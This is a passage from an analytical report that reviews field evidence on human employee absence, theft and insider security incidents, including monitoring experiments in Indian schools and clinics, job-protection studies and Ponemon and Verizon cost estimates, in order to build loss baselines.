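Legitimate reasons seem to explain less than half of the absence among Indian health workers. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes weekly visits over more than a year to small rural health posts in Rajasthan. The posts were closed 56 percent of the time. The nurse was on duty elsewhere in the area in only 12 percent of those cases, so the posts were closed for some other reason about 49 percent of the time. Some of that must have been ordinary leave, but no normal leave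 allowance covers half the year.

Dhaliwal and Hanna make a similar calculation for Karnataka's doctors. If every doctor spent five days a month in the field and took two days of leave, visitors should find 77 percent of them at work, but they found 36 percent. So even with these generous allowances, about two-thirds of the absence has no legitimate explanation.

These calculations don't apply to teachers, who usually have fewer reasons to be off-site but are also absent less. Duflo and colleagues consider the absence rate among India's teachers too high for official duties to explain fully, though such duties could still explain a good part of it. A baseline should therefore report total and unexcused absence separately. Absences recorded as "authorized" also call for some caution, because the supervisor who authorizes an absence may be helping to hide it, as happened in one of the experiments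 below.

### Three attempts to get staff to come to work

Duflo and colleagues tested cameras in schools, Banerjee and colleagues tested time-stamping machines for nurses, and Dhaliwal and Hanna tested fingerprint readers in health centers. Each team randomly chose which workplaces got the new system and used unannounced visits to measure the result. The nurse figures in the table are for Mondays at health posts with a single nurse.

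| System | What happened to absent staff | Present without it | Present with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras for teachers, over 30 months | Lost 50 rupees per day missed, up to a limit | 58% | 79% |
| Time stamps for nurses, first six months | Pay cuts for the worst attenders | 30% | 59% |
| Time stamps for nurses, next eight months | Usually nothing, because officials excused them | 43% | 43% |
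| Fingerprints for nurses, technicians and pharmacists | No loss of leave or pay | 40% | 47% |
| Fingerprints for doctors | No loss of leave or pay | 31% | 32% |

### Why the cameras worked

Seva Mandir, a nonprofit, runs small village schools in Rajasthan, each with one teacher and about 20 pupils. When the teacher is absent, the school is closed. Before the experiment, Seva Mandir scolded teachers who were often absent and threatened to dismiss them, but 44 percent of teachers were absent when researchers checked in August 2003.

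Seva Mandir then gave 57 schools a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers in 56 comparison schools kept their flat salary of 1,000 rupees a month, then about $23. In the camera schools, monthly pay depended on the number of days credited, which included holidays and training:

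pay in rupees = 500 + 50 × (days credited − 10), but never less than 500

A teacher credited with 20 days still earned 1,000 rupees, while one with 26 days earned 1,300.

Absence in the camera schools fell to half the rate in the comparison schools. Teachers did not seem to compensate by working less while at school, since visitors to open schools found them teaching just as often. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. There was also little cheating. Researchers could compare a surprise visit with that day's photographs in 1,337 cases, and only 4 percent of these involved a teacher who was away in the middle of the day but photographed before and after.

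Teachers with cameras faced both daily monitoring and a new pay rule. Duflo and colleagues separated the effects of the two using a quirk in the pay formula. A teacher who has only five credited days with five working days left in the month can't get above ten, so coming to work earns nothing extra. On the first day of the next month, attendance starts to count toward pay again. Teachers in this position became noticeably more likely to come in when the month changed, while those who had already passed ten days did not. The cameras recorded everyone throughout, so monitoring alone would not produce this pattern. The researchers' statistical model also suggests that pay can explain the whole improvement. Giving some schools cameras without the pay rule would have been a more direct test, but it was not feasible.

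Seva Mandir didn't fire any teachers in either group during the experiment. It didn't need to, because the formula reduced pay automatically, and no supervisor had to confront anyone or judge an excuse. The effect lasted but got smaller. Four years after the program started, attendance was 72 percent in the camera schools and 61 percent in the others.

### How officials undid the nurse program

Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses in the same region. It installed time-stamping machines at health posts, and nurses had to stamp and sign a register three times on each monitored day. Seva Mandir passed the records to the district health administration, which was supposed to cut the pay of any nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month. A second such month would lead to suspension.

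At first, attendance on monitored days was about twice as high as at comparison posts. The estimated difference was 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost 30, partly because researchers made few Monday visits to the comparison posts. But the later collapse in attendance is clear from both the visits and the nurses' own registers. By July 2007, only about a quarter of the monitored nurses were present on Mondays, a smaller share than at the comparison posts.

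The registers showed nurses working fewer and fewer days, but no increase in unexcused absence. Instead, nurses claimed more "exempt days" for duties elsewhere, and more of their machines broke. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. A nurse whose machine was broken didn't have to stamp until she got a replacement, which staff couldn't deliver if she was absent.

Officials at the local health center had to approve exempt days. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that the number of official meetings had not risen. The new exemptions were mostly for fieldwork such as surveys, where nobody could check whether the nurse had gone. The officials either handed out these excuses or accepted ones the nurses had made up.

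The head of the district had proposed the penalties, so the health officials could hardly refuse them. But the officials also had to deal with angry nurses, and excusing the absences let them avoid that conflict while keeping the rules on paper. Patients put little pressure on them to enforce the rules. Most people in the area already went to private providers or traditional healers, and the number of patients at the posts didn't rise even while the nurses were coming in.

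### Fingerprints without penalties

Karnataka's government designed its own attendance system and meant to use it across the state if it worked. It put fingerprint readers in 140 of 322 primary health centers. Staff scanned a thumb on arrival and departure, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital. The government planned to deduct unauthorized absences from employees' leave, some of which they can exchange for cash if they don't use it.

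It never made the deductions. Under civil service rules, an employee first had to receive a written notice and have a chance to reply, and a sub-district officer then had to reject the explanation. For the more valuable kind of leave, the rules also required a second notice and reply, and then the request had to go to a director in the capital and on to a different department. Sub-district officers approved almost every exemption. They told the researchers they expected doctors at work only about 16 days a month.

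The machines still had some effect on nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, mostly by getting them to arrive earlier in the morning. Dhaliwal and Hanna think these employees worried more than doctors did about looking bad to their superiors. They also had more to lose, because government jobs paid better than private ones, according to nursing students. Doctors could find good private jobs, and a fifth of the health centers already had an unfilled post for a doctor. State officials feared that strict enforcement would drive more doctors away.

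Some evidence suggests that the extra attendance helped patients. The share of babies with a low birth weight was 4.6 percentage points lower around the centers with fingerprint readers than the 17.7 percent elsewhere. But the survey covered only 778 births, and the difference could fairly easily be due to chance. J-PAL, the research center that ran the evaluation, reports in *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* that Karnataka later ended the program because it had not improved doctors' attendance.

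### What the rates say about loss

In both government programs, officials had detailed evidence of who was absent and mostly did nothing with it. Better detection does little to reduce losses unless someone has the power and the motive to act on the evidence. The fingerprint readers raised attendance somewhat without penalties, so being observed has some effect, but it was much smaller than the effect of the cameras and their pay rule. The whole gap can't be attributed to penalties because the settings differ too much. Seva Mandir's teachers were on short contracts with a small organization that could change how they were paid, while the government's doctors had secure posts.

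For officials, absence at these levels may be a tolerated loss, in the sense that preventing more of it would cause them more trouble than it saves, since enforcement brings complaints and vacancies. But pupils and patients bear most of the harm, and they have little say in how much absence is tolerated. Jensen and Meckling's defense of agency costs therefore doesn't apply here.

Part of the absence may also be a hidden form of pay. Many people in Karnataka told Dhaliwal and Hanna that the government could compete for doctors only because its jobs were flexible. If so, a state that enforced full attendance would have to raise salaries, so it would save less than the wages it now pays for days not worked.

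The wages paid to absent workers are a poor measure of the harm their absence causes. When the only teacher at a village school stays home, the school loses one day's modest pay, but 20 children lose a day of lessons. A nurse's absence from a health post with almost no patients also costs the state a day's pay, but it may do the village very little harm.

An employer loses wages to absence only when it pays workers for the days they miss. Seva Mandir paid teachers in the comparison schools their full salary although they missed 42 percent of days, so roughly 42 percent of that money paid for days without teaching. In the camera schools, each missed day usually reduced a teacher's pay by the daily rate of 50 rupees, so Seva Mandir lost lessons but no wages to most absences.

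Employers in rich countries can usually stop paying people who don't turn up and eventually dismiss them, so these rates are a poor estimate of those employers' losses. The rates are more useful as a warning about what can happen when pay is secure and nobody acts on absence. For that purpose, reasonable figures for total absence are 20 to 25 percent among teachers and 35 to 40 percent among health workers. Unexcused absence is somewhat lower in both groups.

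## Finding out whether monitoring and job security change behavior

Cameras and a pay rule halved absence among Seva Mandir's teachers, while fingerprint readers without penalties had almost no effect on absence among Karnataka's doctors. Employers in richer countries have also tightened or loosened their checks, or gained or lost the power to dismiss people. Some of these changes happened in ways that let researchers measure their effects. The results help show how well a loss rate measured at one employer applies to another.

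### Why comparing employers misleads

Comparing employers that monitor their staff with employers that don't can be misleading, because employers with more theft have more reason to monitor. Suppose a restaurant chain loses 3 percent of sales to staff theft, and monitoring software cuts that to 2 percent. A rival chain loses 1 percent and never thought the software worth buying. A survey of both chains would find twice the rate of theft at the one that monitors, even though monitoring reduced theft there.

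The comparison can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. A well-run company may monitor its staff, pay them well and check their references, and any of the three could be keeping theft down.

A natural experiment avoids much of this trouble. It is a change that happens for reasons unrelated to how the employees in question were behaving, such as a new labor agreement, or an installer's schedule that reaches one branch in March and another in September. Researchers can compare how much losses changed in the two branches over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. If weekly theft falls from $100 to $70 in the branch with the software and from $100 to $90 in the branch still waiting for it, the estimated effect is

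(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20 dollars a week

The second bracket removes whatever affected both branches, such as a quiet spring. The method fails if the company sent the installer first to branches where theft was already rising or falling faster than elsewhere. An employer can rule that out by choosing at random which branches get more or less monitoring, but few employers will deliberately monitor a branch less.

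### Looser checks at call centers and tighter ones in restaurants

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) studied callers at a telephone fundraising company. The callers earned more when more people agreed to donate, so they could gain by reporting pledges that nobody had made. To discourage this, the company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. It ran an experiment in which it varied how strict this checking appeared to callers at different sites, and it used its own callbacks to measure how many pledges were false.

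Some callers invented more pledges when checking seemed looser, as a purely self-interested person would. A substantial proportion did not change their behavior. Those who took advantage tended to think the company treated its employees badly.

An average would not show this split. Suppose false pledges rise from 2 to 5 percent of all pledges when checks are relaxed. Every caller may have become slightly less honest, or a fifth of them may have gone from 2 to 17 percent while the rest did not change. The company loses the same amount either way, but in the second case it could reverse nearly all of the increase by checking only that fifth, if it could identify them.

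Callers who behaved the same when the checks changed weren't necessarily honest. Some may have invented a few pledges however closely they were checked, and others may not have noticed the change. Callers might also have learned to exploit lax checking if it had lasted for years. Still, other evidence suggests that many people behave well when nobody is watching. About three-quarters of the players in Höglinger and Jann's die game did not cheat, and even the village teachers on flat pay came to work more than half the time.

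Restaurants offer a test of the opposite change, stricter monitoring. Servers have good opportunities to steal because the ordering software usually lets them correct a bill or give a customer a free drink after a mistake. A dishonest server can take cash for a drink, record it as free and keep the money. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) used theft and sales data from 392 restaurants, owned by five firms, that adopted a product that searches these records for signs of theft. The restaurants adopted it at different times, and the researchers argue that the timing was unrelated to how much theft each one had.

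Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud* reports that theft fell by 22 percent and that revenue rose by $2,982 a week per restaurant, or about 7 percent. That puts weekly revenue at about $42,600. If the whole increase came from the 22 percent drop in theft, servers would have been stealing about $13,600 a week, nearly a third of revenue. That is implausibly high, so most of the gain must have come from somewhere else, or from kinds of theft that the software did not count.

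Servers who could no longer steal safely may have put more effort into selling, which raises their tips. They may also have assumed that the manager was now watching everything they did. Either explanation would mean that the thefts visible in the data were a small part of what the restaurants had been losing through weak oversight.

The published version of *Cleaning House* attributes the fall in theft mainly to changed behavior and less to staff turnover, which could also have reduced theft by replacing dishonest servers with honest ones. Theft could also have shifted to forms the software doesn't detect. A server who stops faking free drinks may start taking steaks home, which would raise the restaurant's food costs without lowering its recorded sales. The higher revenue makes it unlikely that servers found other ways to pocket customers' payments, but it doesn't rule out theft of food.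 All five firms had chosen to buy the product, so the effect may be smaller in restaurants whose owners see no need for it.

Olin Business School's *Olin research* (2019) describes a later study in which servers' thefts influenced those of their coworkers. In simulations based on the data, doubling one worker's usual theft raised the restaurant's average loss by 76 percent. If ten servers each stole the same amount, doubling one server's theft would add only 10 percent, so most of the increase would have to come from the others. An employer that deters one heavy thief may therefore save much more than that person was taking. Tat Chan, one of the researchers, says people steal less when they know someone is monitoring them.

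### What monitoring does to goodwill

Employees who resent surveillance can retaliate in ways that theft reports don't record. They can stop staying late to finish work, or stop helping new colleagues. Psychologists call such voluntary helpfulness organizational citizenship behavior. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to it when an employer began monitoring internet use.

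At first, monitoring reduced cyberloafing. Employees worried more that using the internet for private purposes would get them punished or compromise their privacy. But monitoring also made them less helpful. Four months after it began, the reduction in cyberloafing had not lasted, but employees were still doing less for the organization than they would have without monitoring.

Monitoring can save working time at first but lose time overall if it also reduces voluntary help. As a hypothetical example, suppose monitoring recovers 15 minutes of working time per employee per day for 80 working days and nothing after that, but permanently reduces voluntary help by 5 minutes a day. After 80 days, the employer is ahead by 800 minutes per employee. After 240 days, about a working year, the lost help has cancelled that gain, and the employer then loses 5 minutes per employee per day. An employer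 that tracked only web logs would see the early gain fade but miss the lost help.

The study was a quasi-experiment: the researchers compared people with and without monitoring but did not assign them at random, so some other difference between the groups could account for part of the result. It is also unclear why the cyberloafing came back. Employees may have noticed that nobody was being punished, much as the Rajasthan nurses found that officials would excuse their absences, or they may have got used to being watched.

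Smaller experiments by members of the same team also suggest that monitoring lowers morale. *A Field Experiment for Understanding the Unintended Impact of Internet Monitoring* (Jiang, Siponen and Tsohou, 2019) found that monitoring made employees less satisfied with the internet policy, less helpful, and less interested in the work for its own sake, but slightly more motivated by outside rewards. *Examining the Side Effects of Organizational Internet Monitoring on Employees* (Jiang, Tsohou and colleagues, 2020) tested for similar effects among 70 employees of a software company. It is a revised version of the 2019 paper, so the two should count as a single piece of evidence.

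Monitoring could improve or worsen job performance. Jiang found in *Understanding the Impact of Cyberloafing-Related Internet Monitoring* that cyberloafing went with worse performance among employees who work mainly for outside rewards, so reducing it should help them. But employees with more interest in the work itself also performed better, and monitoring reduced that interest. The same software could therefore raise output among bored salespeople but lower it among researchers who are interested in their work.

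Revenue at the restaurants went up when monitoring began, which seems to contradict this, but the restaurants used a different kind of monitoring. Looking for faked bills threatens only servers who steal, and honest servers may be glad to see them caught, whereas recording everybody's web use also affects people who check the news for two minutes a day. Software that watches employees in their own homes might cause even more resentment, but results from restaurants and offices can't show how much.

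### Whether secure jobs raise absence

Monitoring affects how likely an employer is to notice misbehavior, and job security affects what the employer can do about it. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and Employment Protection*, expected that people who are hard to dismiss would take more days off, and tested this in three settings. In all three, the absences could have been due to genuine illness, so the results are harder to interpret than evidence of stolen cash.

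Ichino and Riphahn first looked at Germany, where public-sector employees become almost impossible to dismiss once they have reached 40 and worked in the sector for 15 years. In a 2001 survey of 6,737 full-time workers, protected employees reported 16.1 days of sick leave a year, compared with 10.3 for other public-sector employees. But the protected group is older by definition, and older people are ill more often. After adjusting for age, health, education and type of job, Ichino and Riphahn estimated absence at 5.8 percent of working days for the protected group and 4.2 percent for private-sector employees. The adjustments removed about a third of the raw gap within the public sector. Differences in health that the survey didn't measure could explain some of the rest.

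In Italy, protection against dismissal depended on firm size. A firm with more than 15 employees that lost a dismissal case had to take the worker back and pay all the wages missed during the lawsuit, which usually lasted at least a year. For smaller firms, the cost was at most six months' wages. Absence averaged 2.7 percent of working days in larger firms and 1.6 percent in small ones, after similar adjustments. The data divided firms at 20 employees instead of 16, which probably slightly understates the gap.

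Monitoring is another systematic difference that could explain so large a gap, though Ichino and Riphahn find it difficult to think of one. In a firm of six, everyone notices an absence and somebody has to do the missing person's work, so small firms get a good deal of monitoring without paying for it.

Their third setting compares the same people before and after they gained job security. A large Italian bank could dismiss new staff at will during their first three months, after which they had full legal protection. Ichino and Riphahn followed 858 people hired between January 1993 and February 1995 for a year each. They were off sick for 0.68 percent of working time during probation and 1.50 percent afterwards. Over a 240-day working year, those rates equal about 1.6 and 3.6 days.

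The time of year doesn't explain the change, since the result was almost the same after adjusting for the month people joined. Ichino and Riphahn (2005) point out in *The effect of employment protection on worker effort* that absence would rise smoothly if newcomers were gradually learning how often their colleagues stay at home, or gradually trying less hard to impress. They instead found a jump when protection began, particularly among men. People who had put off a minor operation until their jobs were safe would also cause a jump, but that effect should fade within a few months.

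Selection can't explain the increase either, because the data follow each of the 858 people for 52 weeks spanning the change. But the data don't show how much of the extra absence was shirking. Some protected employees may have called in sick when they were well, while others may have been ill all along and gone to work only while the bank could dismiss them. Ichino and Riphahn note that people who work while sick may infect colleagues or take longer to recover, so some of the extra days off may have cost the bank little or even saved it money. For this reason, they decline to recommend weaker protection.

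The jump also probably overstates the effect that permanent insecurity would have. Almost anyone can manage perfect attendance for 12 weeks with a secure career at the end of it, but it is harder to keep that up for 20 years, or to care about a job that never becomes secure.

Job protection weakened in Chicago's schools in 2004, when an agreement between the school district and the teachers' union let principals dismiss teachers with less than five years' experience for any reason, without the usual hearing. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, estimates that teacher absences fell by roughly 10 percent and that frequent absence became 25 percent less common.

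Most of that came from changes in who was teaching. Jacob found only modest signs that young teachers without tenure came to work more often because they feared dismissal. If a typical teacher had been absent 10 days a year, the policy would have reduced that by one day, and changed behavior would account for less than half of the reduction.

This kind of selection makes it difficult to tell whether fear of dismissal makes people work harder, but it is also one of the ways dismissal reduces an employer's losses. Every loss rate measured in an ordinary company already describes people who were hired and have not yet been fired. The larger fall in frequent absence suggests that dismissal matters most for a small group who are away a lot, and whose departure lowers the average absence rate.

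The Chicago effect is far smaller than the one at the bank, where absence more than doubled. The bank's staff went overnight from almost no protection to nearly complete protection. Chicago principals gained a power they could choose not to use, just as Karnataka's officials could choose not to deduct leave.

### Theft after a pay cut

Employees can also start stealing more when neither the checks nor the penalties have changed. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied three American factories owned by a company that had lost two large contracts. To avoid layoffs, the company cut everyone's pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of the factories. Pay stayed the same at the third, which had not worked on those contracts.

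Greenberg arranged for workers at the two affected factories to hear about the pay cut in different ways. At one, the company president spoke to staff for about 90 minutes, showed charts of the missing revenue, said repeatedly how much he regretted the cut and spent an hour answering questions. At the other, a vice president announced it in 15 minutes, took one or two questions and left to catch a plane.

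Staff from headquarters counted tools and supplies every week without knowing what Greenberg expected to find. During the ten-week pay cut, the share of inventory that nobody could account for averaged 3.7 percent at the factory on full pay, 5.7 percent where the president had explained the cut, and 8.9 percent where the vice president had made a short announcement without explaining it. The three rates were about equal before the cut and again after normal pay returned. Of the 52 employees still at the factory with the short announcement, 12 resigned during the cut, compared with one at the other two factories combined.

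Losses rose and then fell back as pay changed, which is fairly persuasive evidence that pay affected them. The evidence that the two announcements had different effects is weaker. They were assigned at random, but to only one factory each. Ten weekly counts show how steady losses were at each factory, but not whether another factory would have reacted in the same way. The announcements also differed in length, information, expressed regret and the speaker's rank, and any of these might have affected losses. Some of the employees who resigned may also have taken tools when they left.

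Greenberg treats all the missing inventory as theft. If clerical errors and other innocent causes made up a constant 2 percentage points of it, theft was 6.9 percent at the worst-affected factory and 1.7 percent at the one on full pay. The first rate is four times the second, compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures. These percentages can't be compared with retail shrinkage, because Greenberg measures losses as a share of inventory and retailers measure them as a share of sales.

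It is also unclear whether employees took things to make up for lost wages or to hurt the company. Greenberg didn't ask, because questions about theft would have put them on their guard. The motive affects what a company should do next, since locking up the valuable tools might stop employees who want to make up for lost wages but leave those who want to hurt the company free to break something.

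Sudden pay cuts are unusual, but longer-lasting differences in pay may matter too. strategy+business summarizes a study of convenience-store chains which found that how staff are paid relative to similar workers nearby affects how much cash and inventory goes missing. Chains that pay well may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they hire, which is a weakness of any comparison between employers. The summary also gets a detail of Greenberg's study wrong, describing his factory workers as retail employees.

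The way workers are paid can also create misbehavior. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List describe an experiment in which more than 80 workers made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers according to how they performed relative to one another made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also led to considerable cheating and to sabotage of coworkers. A company that looked only at calls and donations could judge the new contract a success and miss the sabotage.

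### Carrying a loss rate from one employer to another

The table shows how much losses changed in each comparison. Where a study gives only a percentage change, the table sets the higher loss at 100.

| Comparison | Lower loss | Higher loss | Higher divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of new bank staff: on probation, then protected | 0.68% | 1.50% | 2.2 |
| Absence in Italy: small firms, larger firms | 1.6% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
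| Absence in Germany: private sector, protected public sector | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.4 |
| Absence of Chicago teachers: after easier dismissal, before | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Theft in restaurants: with monitoring software, without | 78 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Missing factory inventory: full pay, cut explained | 3.7% | 5.7% | 1.5 |
| Missing factory inventory: full pay, cut barely explained | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.4 |

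Anyone who applies one employer's loss rate to another, knowing little about the controls or pay at either, should probably allow for a factor of about two in both directions. This is a judgment based on a few workplaces. For retail stock, it would widen the central estimate of 0.46 percent of sales to a range of 0.23 to 0.92 percent. That range does not include the earlier uncertainty about how much of the missing stock employees took.

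The factor of two describes only the difference between ordinary workplaces, all of which had some controls. The restaurants without the new software still had managers, and the protected German employees could still lose their jobs for severe misconduct. None of these studies measured what employees would take if nobody counted the stock and nobody could be fired, so doubling a normal loss rate doesn't give the loss without controls.

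A usable baseline therefore needs a short description beside each number of who checked and how often, what happened to people who were caught, and how employees were paid. For example, another employer can compare itself with the 1.5 percent absence rate at a large Italian bank only if the rate is described as the share of working time that new staff were off sick once they had full protection against dismissal.

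The number also can't show how much of the good behavior depends on the controls. Suppose two warehouses each lose 1 percent of their stock to employees. In the first, staff would take 10 percent if they could, and guards prevent most of it. In the second, most people wouldn't steal anyway, and the single camera by the door makes little difference. Some callers didn't change their behavior when checks became laxer, which suggests that many workplaces contain both kinds of people. To learn the mix, a manager could relax one check at a few randomly chosen sites, keep measuring losses there, and see how many employees take advantage.

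## Estimating the cost of security incidents caused by insiders

Researchers estimate the cost of insider security incidents by adding up what organizations spend to investigate and repair them. Stock counts and time diaries don't capture the loss when an employee copies a customer database or types a password into a fraudster's website. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) gives the best-known estimate, an average of $19.5 million a year among organizations that had a serious incident. Only about a quarter of that comes from insiders who acted maliciously.

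### Malicious, careless and deceived insiders

An insider incident is a security incident that someone with authorized access causes, in one of three ways:

- **Malicious:** a salesperson downloads the client list before joining a competitor.
- **Careless:** a clerk emails patient records to the wrong address.
- **Deceived:** an accountant enters a password on a fake login page, and an outsider uses it to get in.

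Sources disagree about whether to count outsiders who steal an employee's login details as insiders. Ponemon Institute does, even though the employee may have done nothing wrong. Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes a yearly review of security incidents, classes them as external actors. It also treats former employees as external.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied cases, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The share that involves insiders depends heavily on the definition:

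| What counts | Percent of breaches |
|---|---|
| Any unintentional human contribution, such as falling for a trick | 62 |
| An employee, contractor or other insider as the actor | 12 |
| Mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person | 8 |
| Deliberate misuse of access | 3 |
| Deliberate misuse for money, espionage or a grudge | Roughly 1 |

The last row is an estimate. Verizon lists convenience as a motive in 60 percent of misuse breaches, money in 33 percent, and espionage and grudges in 4 percent each. These percentages exclude cases with unknown motives, so the estimate assumes that those cases resemble the rest. Reading the 62 percent as a measure of employee dishonesty overstates that dishonesty about fiftyfold.

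These shares can also change when employees' behavior doesn't. Deliberate misuse fell from 8 percent of breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition to 3 percent in the 2026 edition, while more complex attacks, mostly by outsiders, rose from 36 to 61 percent. If misuse stayed at 80 cases while total breaches grew from 1,000 to 2,667, its share would fall from 8 to 3 percent. Verizon also attributes some of the decline to changes in which organizations contribute cases and how well those contributors can detect malicious insiders.

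### How Ponemon Institute reaches $19.5 million

For the 2026 study, Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations. It multiplied the average number of incidents by the average cost of each:

| Kind of incident | Incidents per organization per year | Cost per incident | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
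| Stolen login details | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

The incident counts are not quite consistent. An average of 25.4 incidents at each of 354 organizations would total about 9,000, but the Ponemon Institute reports analyzing 7,490, or 21.2 per organization. At the lower average, with the same mix of incidents, the yearly cost would be about $16.2 million.

Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) explains the method in more detail. The 2026 study uses the same seven cost activities, from monitoring to remediation, but other things may have changed. It interviewed about 25 people per organization, for example, compared with fewer than four in 2022. The 2022 procedure was as follows:

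1. Recruit organizations that had at least one material insider incident in the past year.
2. Interview several people at each, mostly in security and IT.
3. For each type of cost, ask them to mark their estimate of direct spending on a line between a lower and an upper limit, then estimate indirect costs and lost business separately.
4. Collect these estimates for four consecutive weeks and multiply by 13 to get a year.

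Respondents did not have to supply financial accounts. Ponemon Institute says this protects confidentiality and gets more people to respond, but the $747,107 figure, which looks precise, therefore probably comes from marks that respondents made on a line.

Multiplying by 13 is sound if the four weeks are typical. Suppose an organization has one incident a year, costing $500,000. If researchers pick the four weeks at random, they will usually estimate an annual cost of zero and occasionally $6.5 million, and the average over many organizations will be about right. But if they choose the weeks in which the incident happened, they will estimate $6.5 million every time. Ponemon Institute doesn't explain how it chose the weeks.

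The total also includes costs other than damage. Researchers use staff time to estimate internal costs, so a security analyst's salary counts toward the cost of an incident even if the employer would have paid it anyway. Technology, including software licenses and a share of the purchase price of equipment, accounts for 30 percent of the cost in the 2026 study. Some of this is spending on monitoring, which Jensen and Meckling separate from residual loss. An organization that buys expensive detection software could therefore appear to lose more to insiders even if it has fewer incidents.

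Companies that sell security products have paid for much of this research. ObserveIT and IBM sponsored Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), the 2022 edition carries Proofpoint's branding, and DTEX sponsored Ponemon's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026). DTEX's download page for the 2026 report advertises that companies with an insider risk program save $8.2 million. The report also credits controls on privileged accounts with saving $6.1 million and software that analyzes user behavior with saving $5.1 million. These savings total $19.4 million, nearly the whole average cost, so they must overlap or partly reflect other differences between the companies.

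Sponsorship doesn't make the estimates wrong, and Ponemon Institute discloses several weaknesses. In 2022, it wrote that its sampling was not scientific, that margins of error could not be applied, and that the sample probably overrepresented companies with more mature security programs.

### Why the average doesn't fit most organizations

Ponemon Institute's sample includes only organizations that had insider incidents, and many of them are large. In 2022, Ponemon reported that half had more than 5,000 employees. A hypothetical economy shows how this can affect an average.

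In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 10 are large and 990 are small. In a given year, five large firms each have an insider incident that costs $10 million, and 99 small firms each have one that costs $100,000. Total losses are $59.9 million.

| Firms in the average | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 firms | $59,900 |
| The 104 firms with an incident | $576,000 |
| A sample of affected firms, half large and half small | $5.05 million |

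The typical firm lost nothing, so leaving out unaffected firms raises the average loss almost tenfold. Recruiting too many large firms raises it almost ninefold again. The resulting estimate is 84 times the true average, although every firm answered accurately.

The 2026 figures for small organizations show that something like this has happened. Those with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million, which is at least $17,800 per employee. Those with more than 75,000 spent $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee. If each of the UK's 1.43 million businesses with employees lost $8.9 million, the total would be $12.7 trillion, nearly twice the turnover of the UK's non-financial business economy (at $1.30 to the pound).

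Reported costs are very different in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a representative survey of 2,112 businesses commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. In the previous 12 months, 43 percent of businesses had identified a breach or attack of any kind, including attempts that failed. The median cost of the most disruptive breach or attack was £0. Five percent of affected businesses, or about 2 percent of all businesses, put that cost above £4,000.

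Even 25 incidents at £4,000 each would cost only £100,000, compared with about £6.8 million for Ponemon Institute's small organizations. The UK figures cover attacks by outsiders as well as insiders, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing (fraudulent messages or websites). But the figures rely on the incidents businesses noticed and their own estimates of the cost. DSIT also warns that a survey of this size can't measure rare, expensive incidents well, so the figures are a better guide to an ordinary business's losses than to a bank's worst possible losses.

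### How much of the cost comes from malice

Ponemon Institute attributes $4.7 million of the $19.5 million, or 24 percent, to malicious insiders, 53 percent to carelessness, and 23 percent to stolen login details. The 24 percent is the starting point for estimating what employees cost an organization by pursuing their own interests, since a clerk who mistypes an address gains nothing from the mistake.

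But some carelessness involves self-interest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* (2026), the careless category includes both people who ignore IT warnings and people who accidentally press the wrong button. Ignoring a warning to avoid an update is close to shirking. If a third of the cost of carelessness came from people saving themselves effort, the self-interested share of the total cost would rise from 24 to 42 percent, but none of these sources measures the actual fraction.

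Deliberate acts can also be fairly innocent. Verizon's example of a convenience breach is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. The employee knowingly breaks a rule but isn't trying to harm the employer. A baseline for comparison with AI agents should keep such cases separate from theft and accidents.

For the largest organizations, we can turn the malicious share into a rough loss rate. An organization with 75,000 employees would take in $15 billion a year, assuming revenue of $200,000 per employee. The $28.4 million average is 0.19 percent of that revenue, and the malicious share, 24 percent of the average, is about 0.05 percent. This rate is too high because it includes some monitoring spending and describes only affected organizations, but it also omits undetected incidents, which would raise it. Ponemon Institute's malicious category also includes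 fraud, so adding the 0.05 percent to a separate estimate of occupational fraud would count some losses twice.

### Why the sources give such different numbers

Carelessness causes 53 percent of insider incidents in the Ponemon Institute's study, while mistakes cause 8 percent of all breaches in Verizon's. Most of this gap arises because Verizon's total includes breaches caused by outsiders, which are the majority.

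The two sources largely agree on the ratio of careless to malicious incidents when they are compared using similar definitions. Excluding incidents involving stolen login details, 66 percent of Ponemon Institute's incidents were careless and 34 percent were malicious. Verizon recorded 1,750 breaches from mistakes and 766 from deliberate misuse, a split of 70 to 30. The similarity may be partly coincidence because the samples are so different, but both suggest that carelessness causes about twice as many known insider incidents as deliberate misconduct.

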